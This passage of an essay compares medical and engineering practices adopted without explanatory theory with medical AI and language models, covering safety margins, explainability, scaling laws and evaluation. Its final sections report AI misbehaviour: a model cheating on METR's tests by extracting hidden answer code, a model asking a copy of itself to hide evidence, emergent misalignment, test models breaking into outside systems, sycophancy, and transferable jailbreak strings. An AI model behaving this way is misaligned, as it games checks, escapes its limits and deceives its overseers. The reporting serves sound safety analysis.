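The last US figure looks better than the failure load suggests because the table also includes the strip's own weight. The Canadian code, which already allowed for size, was nearly right at every depth.

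The US code's safety factors for load and strength together gave a margin of about two, enough to cover the error in a beam 925 millimetres deep. But a slab like the one in Toronto, built exactly to the code's limit, could have failed at about three-quarters of the load its designers expected. It would also have given little warning, since the strip had sunk only about a centimetre over a span of 19 metres when it failed.

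Researchers still disagree about why deep members are weaker. Collins and colleagues think the main reason is that deep members have wider cracks, whose rough faces grip each other less. Yu and colleagues reply that this grip carries only a small part of the load in large beams. They emphasise the energy that a growing crack releases, an approach Zdeněk Bažant had applied to beams in the 1980s. Both groups agree that engineers should allow for size. Collins and colleagues also found that even a minimum amount of stirrups suppresses the size effect.

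Code writers were slow to act on these findings. Japan's code allowed for size from the early 1980s and a European model code from 1990, according to Yu and colleagues. They reject the theory behind the Japanese rule but think it made structures much safer than having no rule. ACI added a size factor only in 2019, 52 years after Kani's paper and, as Northwestern University's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant’s Size Effect Law Adopted* recounts, after a long campaign by Bažant. With the depth d in inches, the factor is

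λ = √[2/(1 + d/10)]

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For a slab a metre deep, this reduces the calculated strength by 36 per cent. The change has a cost, because members that used to pass now need more concrete or steel. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reports that it has hurt manufacturers of precast concrete. For the Toronto strip, the new code predicts failure at 394 kilonewtons, which is safe but very cautious.

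### Ranking the safety conditions

The cases suggest that seven conditions may have limited harm. The table ranks them by how much of the record each explains, based mainly on what happened when it was missing. The order is a matter of judgement, because the conditions overlap and nobody varied them one at a time.

| | Condition | Where it was missing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use inside the tested range, with a safety margin | Ferrybridge, flight 261, deep concrete slabs, lithium salt substitutes | Necessary |
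| 2 | Harm that appears quickly and can be traced | Memory loss after ECT, kidney damage from lithium | Necessary for knowing how safe a practice is |
| 3 | Institutions that collect reports and can restrict use | US concrete code before 2019, oversight of flight 261's maintenance | Necessary in some form |
| 4 | A warning measurement with a remedy | Early lithium treatment, deep slabs without stirrups | Necessary where the margin is narrow |
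| 5 | Failures that are local and independent | The Air Force warehouses, the two threads of flight 261's nut | Local failures probably necessary; independence helped |
| 6 | Exposure that people can adjust and stop | Paracetamol overdose, structures in a storm | Helped |
| 7 | An object that does not change | ECT, anaesthesia | Helped |

*Tested range and margin* comes first because its absence accounts for all the structural failures and for the deaths from lithium salt substitutes among people on low-salt diets. Preventing these failures did not require a new theory. But a safety margin protects only against errors of the size its designers expected. A margin of two, generous for an ordinary beam, was too small for a slab more than ten times as deep as the average test beam.

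How fast people corrected a practice depended largely on whether they could trace harm to it. Doctors giving ECT soon looked for ways to prevent broken bones, which plainly came from the seizure, but they still argue about lasting memory loss. A practice can survive even when its harms are hard to trace, as ECT has, but then nobody can say with confidence how much harm it does.

*Institutions* change practice once a harm has been traced. The FDA acted within weeks of the first reported deaths from lithium salt substitutes, whereas ACI's committees took half a century to act on Kani's results. A regulator can also overreact, as the FDA did by keeping its ban long after doctors elsewhere had learned to use lithium safely. Institutions outside government can also change practice, as Harvard's hospitals did by setting their own rules for monitoring anaesthesia.

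A measurement that warns of danger can partly make up for a narrow safety margin, as blood tests do for lithium. But it helps only if there is also an effective remedy, such as the antidote for paracetamol. In Ohio, the cracks appeared two weeks before the roof failed, but the props did not save it.

The importance of *local failures* is harder to judge, because almost every failure on record was local. An anaesthetic accident harms one patient, and even the worst structural failure here, flight 261, destroyed one aircraft. The cases therefore cannot show what happens when failures spread. There is still a good argument that failures need to stay local. All six practices became safer partly because people learned from failures, and they could do so only because each failure left most users unharmed.

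Millions of people take exactly the same molecule, so a drug's failures have never been fully independent. A slow harm could affect many patients before anyone noticed, and they depended on doctors finding the shared flaw in time.

*Adjustable exposure* mattered a great deal in some medical cases. An anaesthetist can reduce the gas within minutes, and a psychiatrist can end a course of ECT after any session. Engineers can't reduce a cooling tower's exposure to a gale, but most towers have stood safely because they had enough safety margin.

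*An unchanging object* ranks last because much of the improvement came from changing the object. Anaesthetists gave up ether, and psychiatrists replaced the old form of electric current. Stability helps mainly by letting evidence accumulate. A paracetamol tablet, for example, contains the same drug now as in 1956. Changes still call for new caution, as anaesthetists learned when they added muscle relaxants.

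### The practices that disappeared

All this evidence comes from practices that survived, which can make a useless safety condition look important. For example, if 80 of 100 unexplained practices have some safety condition and half of each group fails, 40 practices with the condition survive and 10 without it. Someone who studied only the survivors would find the condition in 80 per cent of them and might conclude that it had protected them, although it had made no difference. Basing the ranking on what happened when a condition was missing reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because practices that suffered the worst consequences may have ended and so be missing from the sample.

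In insulin coma therapy, used from the 1930s, psychiatrists gave people with schizophrenia enough insulin to put them into a coma, often dozens of times, and ended each coma with sugar. Like ECT, which many of the same hospitals used, it had no accepted mechanism. It also met several of the conditions. Doctors could adjust the dose, the danger appeared within hours, they had a remedy, and each failure affected only one patient. These conditions did not make it safe, and it killed perhaps 1 patient in 100, and more in some hospitals. Nor could they make it effective. In 1957, Brian Ackner and his colleagues in London reported a controlled trial in which patients did just as well when a barbiturate made them unconscious instead. Psychiatrists soon gave up insulin comas, partly because antipsychotic drugs had arrived.

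Two of the six cases include their own comparison. Phenacetin and paracetamol are closely related painkillers, and doctors adopted both without understanding them. Phenacetin disappeared because it damaged the kidneys, a slow harm that was hard to trace. Americans took lithium as an unmonitored salt substitute and later as a prescription drug with blood tests, and only the second use lasted. Both pairs fit the ranking. But the two forms of lithium also went to different kinds of people, and pairs picked by hand can be chosen because they fit.

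A proper comparison group would cover every treatment or design adopted without an explanatory theory in some period, including those that people later abandoned. Someone who did not know the outcomes would record which of the seven conditions each one met. Researchers would then count deaths and injuries per use rather than treat abandonment as a sign of harm, because people also abandon safe practices when something cheaper comes along. To find out whether the missing theory itself adds danger, they would need a second group of practices that people could explain when they adopted them.

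None of the trials, accident reports and reviews behind the six cases makes this comparison. Lists of failed treatments provide some of the data for it. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified 462 medicines that at least one country had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. Half of the withdrawals came more than six years after the first report of harm, and liver damage was the most common reason. But a list of withdrawn drugs has the opposite bias because it leaves out the drugs that stayed on the market, so it can't show whether the withdrawn ones met fewer of the conditions.

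## Does unexplained medicine justify unexplained AI in the clinic?

Hospitals use programs that look for disease in scans or estimate a patient's risk of dying, and nobody can fully explain how some of them reach their answers. Defenders of these programs often compare them to unexplained treatments. The cardiologist Eric Topol, for example, has written that medicine already accepts "black boxes" such as electroconvulsive therapy (cited in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, 2023). The comparison is fair only if the evidence for the programs is as good as the evidence for the treatments.

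### London's argument

The philosopher Alex John London made the most influential version of this argument in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors rightly prescribe some treatments, such as lithium, because tests show that they help, although nobody knows the mechanism.
2. Causal theories in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so careful testing is usually a better guide than a plausible explanation.
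3. Careful testing can likewise show how accurate a diagnostic program is in a defined use, even if nobody can explain its answers.
4. Choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to explain means more missed disease and more needless treatment.
5. Doctors and regulators should therefore judge a program by its tested accuracy in that use, compared with the alternatives, and not by whether anyone can explain it.

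London has good evidence that theories can mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them, but they developed cancer more often than those who didn't take the supplements. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". But he also says that developers should test a program on data from varied settings, specify the uses they have tested, and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health.

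The argument is weakest where it compares a program to a drug. Lithium trials measured whether patients stayed well, whereas an accuracy test measures whether a program gives the right label. Hatherley and colleagues argue that accurate labels do not guarantee better health, because doctors may ignore or misunderstand them. A program that finds more small tumours may also lead surgeons to remove some that would never have caused harm. London's demand for trials that measure health answers this objection, but it limits his argument to programs that have passed such trials.

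### Average accuracy and the individual patient

Knowing that a treatment works on average is different from knowing that a program's output is right for one patient. A trial can show that lithium prevents relapses without showing whom it will help. A doctor who prescribes it can monitor the patient's mood and the lithium level in their blood, and stop the drug if it fails. But if a program wrongly reports that a patient's eyes are healthy, the patient goes home and the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

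Suppose a program checks 1,000 people for eye disease, 50 of whom have had eye surgery.

| Group | Patients | Correct results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eye surgery | 950 | 925 | 97.4% |
| Previous eye surgery | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The program is 95 per cent accurate overall, but for people who have had surgery it does no better than a coin toss. Testing each group separately would reveal this without any explanation of how the program works, but someone has to think of checking the right group, and the test has to include enough people from it. If only ten people in the test had had surgery, correct results for all ten would still be compatible with an error rate of 26 per cent in that group.

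Even a program that is equally accurate for everyone can be wrong most of the times it reports a disease. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 per cent of ill people and 95 per cent of healthy people, and 1 per cent of patients have the disease. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or 16 per cent, have the disease.

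A device can fail more often in one group of patients even when engineers understand how it works, as they do with the pulse oximeter. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues examined cases in which the device showed an acceptable oxygen reading of 92 to 96 per cent. Blood tests found dangerously low oxygen in 11.7 per cent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients.

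Explanations can reveal errors that accuracy tests miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of them had rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers considered it too risky to use.

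London replies that such a model is accurate about patients who receive the usual care, and that using it to decide who needs that care would be the mistake. He is right, but the researchers recognised the danger because they could read the rule. An accuracy test on past records would have given a program a higher score for learning it. The case also weakens London's claim that interpretability reduces accuracy, since by 2015 Caruana's group had built a readable model that predicted deaths about as well as the best opaque methods they tried.

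Developers can also add an explanation to an opaque program after building it, such as a heat map of the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. Hatherley and colleagues warn that these methods only approximate what the program does. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis learns little from seeing which part of the scan mattered. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Boris Babic and colleagues also wrote in *Science* in 2021 that people overstate the benefits of requiring explanations.

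### Aspirin and lithium as precedents

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out that aspirin always works in the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data, and that people decide how an algorithm works, whereas aspirin's action is a fact of nature. Their paper replies to *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, in which Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended trust in reliable but opaque programs, but the objection applies to London's argument too.

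Developers can freeze a program before testing it, but the conditions around it still change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep predicting severe cancer there, which could lead to needless surgery. Moving a program to a new site can also cause problems. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), who reviewed 34 publications on explainability in medical AI and found no consensus, quote an example from Thailand. At a hospital there, poor lighting made many photographs unusable for a program that had outperformed eye specialists during development.

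A more important difference is that people design algorithms. Nobody can make a version of lithium with a known mechanism, but developers can sometimes build a program that is easier to understand. If they choose an opaque one, they should be able to show what patients gain from it.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that several indicators together can establish an algorithm's reliability without anyone examining how it works internally. They also expect doctors to judge whether its output is reasonable and its input data are good. That may be hard in practice because, as Véliz and colleagues warn, people tend to trust automated advice too much.

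Blackman and Veerapen also quote a philosopher who replies directly to London and calls the comparison with lithium "inapt". Doctors who prescribe lithium can explain the choice to a patient by citing the diagnosis, the trial results and how closely the patient resembles the trial participants. They can also say what would have changed their minds, such as the patient being of an age that the trials hardly covered. If an opaque program chooses the treatment, doctors may not know which facts about the patient affected the choice. The philosopher argues that patients need such reasons to make an informed choice and to persevere through side effects, and that giving reasons is part of treating patients with respect. Doctors could still use an opaque program if they can confirm its answer themselves, or if the patient has little to lose.

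This objection is good because London's example involves a different kind of ignorance. Doctors do not know how lithium works, but they know why they are giving it to a particular patient. With an opaque program, they may not know how it works or why they are using it for that patient. Developers can give doctors some of the missing information by publishing whom they tested the program on and how well it did in each group.

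Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors already make some diagnoses they cannot fully explain, for example by ruling out every alternative. However, a doctor who does this can list what the tests ruled out. Blackman and Veerapen find a compelling case against letting opaque programs act alone, but do not think it extends to every program that advises a doctor.

### How developers built the program

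Developers can describe the data and definitions they used even if they cannot explain the finished network. Some researchers therefore think regulators should require developers to report how they built and tested a program.

*Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) discusses programs that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. One review found 44 different definitions of the condition among such programs. Most left out urine output, although it predicts patients' outcomes better than any other part of the standard definition. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor who receives a warning cannot know how to respond without knowing which definition the developers used.

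Knowing how developers built a program can also reveal bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict costs, as a substitute for medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health records, without having to explain its internal calculations.

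Pierce and colleagues conclude that accuracy is usually enough for today's patient, but that researchers need causal explanations to improve care for future ones. They mention scurvy, which sailors prevented with citrus fruit long before anyone knew why it worked. Later events support their conclusion. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Many people thought the acid prevented scurvy, so they did not see the danger, and the disease broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875.

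### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer before they know why it works. He thinks the debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. But he warns that unexplained answers can interact, as drugs do, and that nobody can predict the interactions by checking one answer at a time.

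Ten drugs can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Twenty can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Researchers cannot test them all, so doctors often discover interactions only after the drugs are on sale.

Hospital programs could interact in a similar way. Suppose one program gives early warning of a dangerous infection, and staff treat the patients it flags so quickly that most survive. If developers train a second program on the hospital's records, it may learn that the warning signs are harmless, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

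Simple programs can also cause problems when they interact. Zittrain describes two Amazon sellers whose programs priced the same biology book in 2011. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, until the cheaper copy cost more than $1.7 million. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $1.7 million in about 41 rounds.

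Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, makes a similar point about the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading sent American share prices plunging for about half an hour. As far as he knows, the designers understood their own algorithms, but nobody could predict what the algorithms would do together.

Explaining each program separately is therefore not enough, but it helps. Anyone who knew both booksellers' rules could have multiplied the two numbers and seen that the prices would keep rising. Similarly, doctors know to check lithium levels when a patient starts taking ibuprofen, because they understand how the kidneys remove lithium. A hospital using two opaque programs would have to test them together, and again whenever either one changed. London's proposal to test each program in its own defined use does not cover this joint testing.

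### How regulators approve medical AI

The FDA already regulates many medical AI programs as medical devices, though Scherer doubted that AI would ever have such a regulator. By January 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, and it does not generally require makers to explain a network's inner workings.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without needing a specialist to interpret the images. It is less opaque than many programs because it has separate detectors for visible signs of disease. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it in a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87 per cent of people with the disease and 91 per cent of those without it, both above targets set in advance. The trial meets many of London's conditions, although it measured accuracy and not whether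 patients kept their sight.

Few other devices have such evidence. Most reach the American market because the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, which often requires no new trial in patients. Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices and found that 660 gave no information about the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and only 6 reported a randomised trial. The makers may have given the FDA more information, but a doctor cannot use unpublished results to judge whether a device suits a particular patient.

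The FDA has begun to address some of these problems. In draft guidance published in January 2025, it asked makers to describe their training data and report results for relevant groups of patients. The agency also lets makers submit a plan for changing an algorithm and testing the changes. If it approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. This partly answers Véliz and colleagues' worry about algorithms that change.

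American law also favors explainable programs. Some programs that advise doctors can avoid FDA review if, among other conditions, doctors can check the basis of the advice themselves. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, so more programs can skip review even if they offer a single recommendation instead of a list. An explainable program may therefore reach doctors with less testing than an opaque one, which is reasonable only if doctors check its reasons.

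The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it properly. This rule did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026, and it does not clearly require anyone to explain how a network works internally.

European data protection law gives individuals a stronger right, but mainly against automated decisions. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. Developers can often find this out, even for an opaque program, by changing the inputs and running it again. It is less clear how the ruling applies when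 a doctor makes the final decision.

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends lower-risk opaque programs if regulators test them rigorously. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that opaque AI cannot meet the standard of justification that a democracy owes its citizens. The paper replies that a regulator can give public reasons for approving a program even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. Those reasons would have to include good test results for the patients who will use the program, but most of the summaries that Lin and colleagues examined do not even describe the patients in the tests.

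## Deep learning compared with the six cases

If a program looks for only one eye disease, a hospital can test it on patients like its own. Chatbots and coding assistants do thousands of jobs, which makes them much harder to test. Most of them run on *language models*, neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to be useful. The four questions also apply to these models: what is unknown, what users can predict, what harm has occurred and what limited it.

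### Known equations, unexplained results

Developers know exactly how they train a network. Simon and colleagues point out that they can inspect all four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the error that training should reduce, and the learning rule. In its simplest form, the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × slope

The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, the slope is how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step. Anyone with access to the computers can record every weight after every step, but doctors have no comparable record of a brain on lithium.

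As with turbulence, though, knowing the rule is not enough to predict what training will produce. Developers have to run the training, and the result holds for that one network, much as a direct simulation gives the friction in one pipe at one speed.

Deep learning is harder to explain than turbulence in one respect. The equations of fluid flow describe a fluid with two measured numbers, its density and viscosity, whereas the training data may be trillions of words, and nobody knows which of their features matter. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, but what they learned was useless for classifying new pictures. The same architecture and learning rule can therefore produce a good classifier or a worthless one, depending on the data, so an explanatory theory would have to describe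 the data as well as the training.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A model's average prediction error is much easier to forecast than its behaviour. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word), N is the number of weights, usually called parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The original values of the constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849.

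The group then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, the formula gives

L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92

An error of 1.92 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone guessing among seven equally likely tokens (e^1.92 ≈ 6.8).

Developers use the law to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data, since training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The 2022 constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the group's two other methods implied about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla.

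Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The team recovered about 240 of the results from a published graph, partly by reading the colour of each dot, and refitted the formula. Their constants were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2022 paper had also reported error margins so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

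The table compares the two sets of constants for three models, the first of which is well inside the range of the original experiments.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Error, 2022 constants | Error, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The predictions agree inside the tested range and diverge outside it, as do those of Blasius's and Prandtl's formulas for pipe friction. The gap in the last row is more than half as large as the improvement that the 2024 constants predict from 10,000 times as much computation.

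### How far the law can be extended

Better fitting does not remove this problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) took four published sets of training results and looked for constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated the resulting formulas to 300 times the computation of the largest training run, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

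Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible score still gave predictions that differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a way to calculate the full range of predictions from all the good fits, so developers can at least see how uncertain a forecast is.

The formula itself may also be wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets almost the same constants as Besiroglu and colleagues, but finds that general-purpose statistical methods fit the Chinchilla data better than the formula does. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. A rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) has smaller errors in most of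 that paper's extrapolation tests.

The constants depend on the training data, as the wear coefficient K depends on the material. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 117 models trained on computer code and obtained a size exponent of 0.49, compared with 0.35 for text. A second formula fitted the code results slightly better, but it implies that the error can approach zero, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies that it can never fall below about 0.22.

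The law is more dependable for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every model's parameter count, or subtracting one, can move the fitted size exponent from 0.20 to 0.48. Such differences arise in practice because researchers disagree about which parameters to count. The recommended balance between size and data still holds. Similarly, an engineer can use Archard's law to choose the better of two designs without knowing how long either will last.

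### The case for a coming theory

Simon and colleagues count scaling laws among five kinds of evidence that an explanatory theory is emerging. Another is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, they can show that a network without nonlinear steps learns the strongest patterns in its data first, as ordinary networks often do. They can also calculate how a network behaves as it becomes infinitely wide, much as physicists use the gas law to describe a huge number of molecules without following any of them.

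One of the empirical laws has a partial explanation. Suppose the error near its lowest point is ½sx², where x is the distance from that point and s is the curvature. The slope is then sx, so each training step multiplies x by (1 − ηs), where η is the learning rate. The distance shrinks only if s is less than 2/η. Above that value, every step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. When researchers train real networks on all their data at every step, the greatest curvature usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can largely explain why it stays there, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

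The fourth kind of evidence concerns settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate. Theory suggests how to rescale them so that values tuned on a small network also work on a large one, much as engineers use wind-tunnel models. This saves expensive trial and error. Lastly, different systems often produce similar results. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random starting noise into almost identical pictures, which suggests that the training data determine much of the result.

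Simon and colleagues admit, however, that nobody knows why the error follows a power law. No framework can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture, and they list predicting them among ten open problems. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) treats the exponents as fixed and investigates what sets the coefficients. Fixed exponents are hard to reconcile with the different exponents for text and code, although the fitted values are uncertain enough that some of the difference may not be real.

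Sceptics say that researchers would have found a theory by now if there were one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that most sciences took decades to mature. They answer the objection that theorists understand only toy networks by saying that partial theories already help developers choose settings. They accept that a theory of training would not by itself explain a model's goals or personality. They compare such a theory to physics, which biology and psychology build on but do not reduce to.

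Their practical examples are thin, though. Engineers could have worked out the most successful one, transferring settings between networks, from experiments and much simpler models. A more serious objection is that the theory is meant to predict averages accurately. Amodei is worried about rare, harmful acts by a particular model, and a theory could predict every scaling exponent correctly but provide no information about those acts. Even if Simon and colleagues are right that a theory is coming, it may not address his concern.

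### Predicting abilities and misbehaviour

Like the formula for lithium levels, a scaling law leaves out what users most want to know. It predicts a model's average error, but not whether the model can write a legal contract or will falsely claim to have written one. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to predict scores on particular tasks from the results of smaller models. Performance followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

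Some misbehaviour has surprised the researchers who found it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, a result that no scaling law had predicted. Some of the answers said that AI should enslave humans.

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) got a more encouraging result when they studied how badly a model might behave over far more requests than anyone can test. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each test request. The highest of these chances rose in a regular way as they added requests, which let them forecast the worst case for up to 1,000 times as many requests. This is an empirical law for misbehaviour, but it assumes the same model and the same kinds of request, so it cannot be used to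 predict how the next model will behave.

### A measurement the model can affect

The non-profit evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

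| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its usual rule makes sense if the model cheated because it could not do the task, but is too harsh if the model could have solved it honestly. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Based on other test scores and the general trend, METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

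A model can influence its own test, whereas lithium in a blood sample cannot change how the flame photometer works. METR found the visible cheating reassuring in one way, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer.

### Incidents in the summer of 2026

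Tests of deep learning models have caused harm outside the laboratory, a risk engineers do not face when they test a pin for wear. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of that kind. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests.

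Slower harms are harder to judge. Most people have had access to capable chatbots only since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the record contains no evidence about harms that take ten years to appear.

### The seven safety conditions

The table applies the conditions that helped to limit harm in the six cases to general-purpose language models.

| Condition | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
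| Use inside the tested range, with a safety margin | Unmet | People can ask for almost anything |
| Harm that appears quickly and can be traced | Partly met | Detailed records, but some harm happens out of sight |
| Institutions that can restrict use | Partly met | Some laws, but much of the checking is voluntary |
| A warning measurement with a remedy | Partly met | Monitoring finds problems, but models can distort tests |
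| Local and independent failures | Unmet | Identical copies share the same flaws |
| Exposure that people can adjust and stop | Partly met | Developers can withdraw a model only if they control every copy |
| An object that does not change | Unmet | New models quickly replace old ones |

The first condition mattered most in the six cases, and it is the hardest for a general-purpose model to meet. A model that recognises 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^47 different ten-token requests. Most would be nonsense, but tests can cover only a tiny fraction of those that make sense. An engineer can also design a beam to carry twice the expected load, but there is no agreed unit for measuring a similar safety margin in a chatbot's honesty.

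Developers do have an advantage in testing, because they can run the same model millions of times from an identical starting point, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. By the 3/n rule, a billion harmless answers would suggest that fewer than about 3 in a billion cause harm. But that estimate applies only if the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, which is doubtful because METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment.

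Good records also make some harm easy to trace. If a developer has kept the exchange that led to a failure, it can replay the exchange and check whether a change to the model prevents a repeat. While monitoring how its own staff used a model, OpenAI found incidents that it reported to METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. But if someone follows a model's bad medical advice at home, the developer may never hear about it.

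An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people and approve of bad ideas, and this shared flaw reached hundreds of millions of users within days. The update had done well in OpenAI's main tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release, far faster than anyone could recall a drug or replace the nuts on a fleet of aircraft. This common-cause failure would have been much more serious if the withdrawal had been slower.

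Different models can share flaws too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that bypassed those models' safety rules, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other companies' products. Using a second model as a check may therefore give less protection than it seems to, as the second thread in flight 261's nut did.

Developers can control exposure most easily when a model runs only on their own computers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. If a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall every copy.

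Deep learning models are often replaced before they have a long record of use, and that record may not apply to the new model, which may have different data and training. Customers can sometimes keep using an old version, which would give them a longer record, but they also keep its known faults.

The rules are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under Californian and EU law. In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, which implies that the company thinks existing rules are insufficient. METR's study of Sol shows the weakness of voluntary checks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that the review did not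 change its conclusions, but that nobody should treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Narrower uses

Some uses of deep learning meet most of the conditions. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a deep learning forecasting model alongside its older one, which solves equations for the atmosphere. Forecasters can test the new model on decades of past weather. Its mistakes become obvious within days, and the older model is a backup that is likely to fail in different ways.

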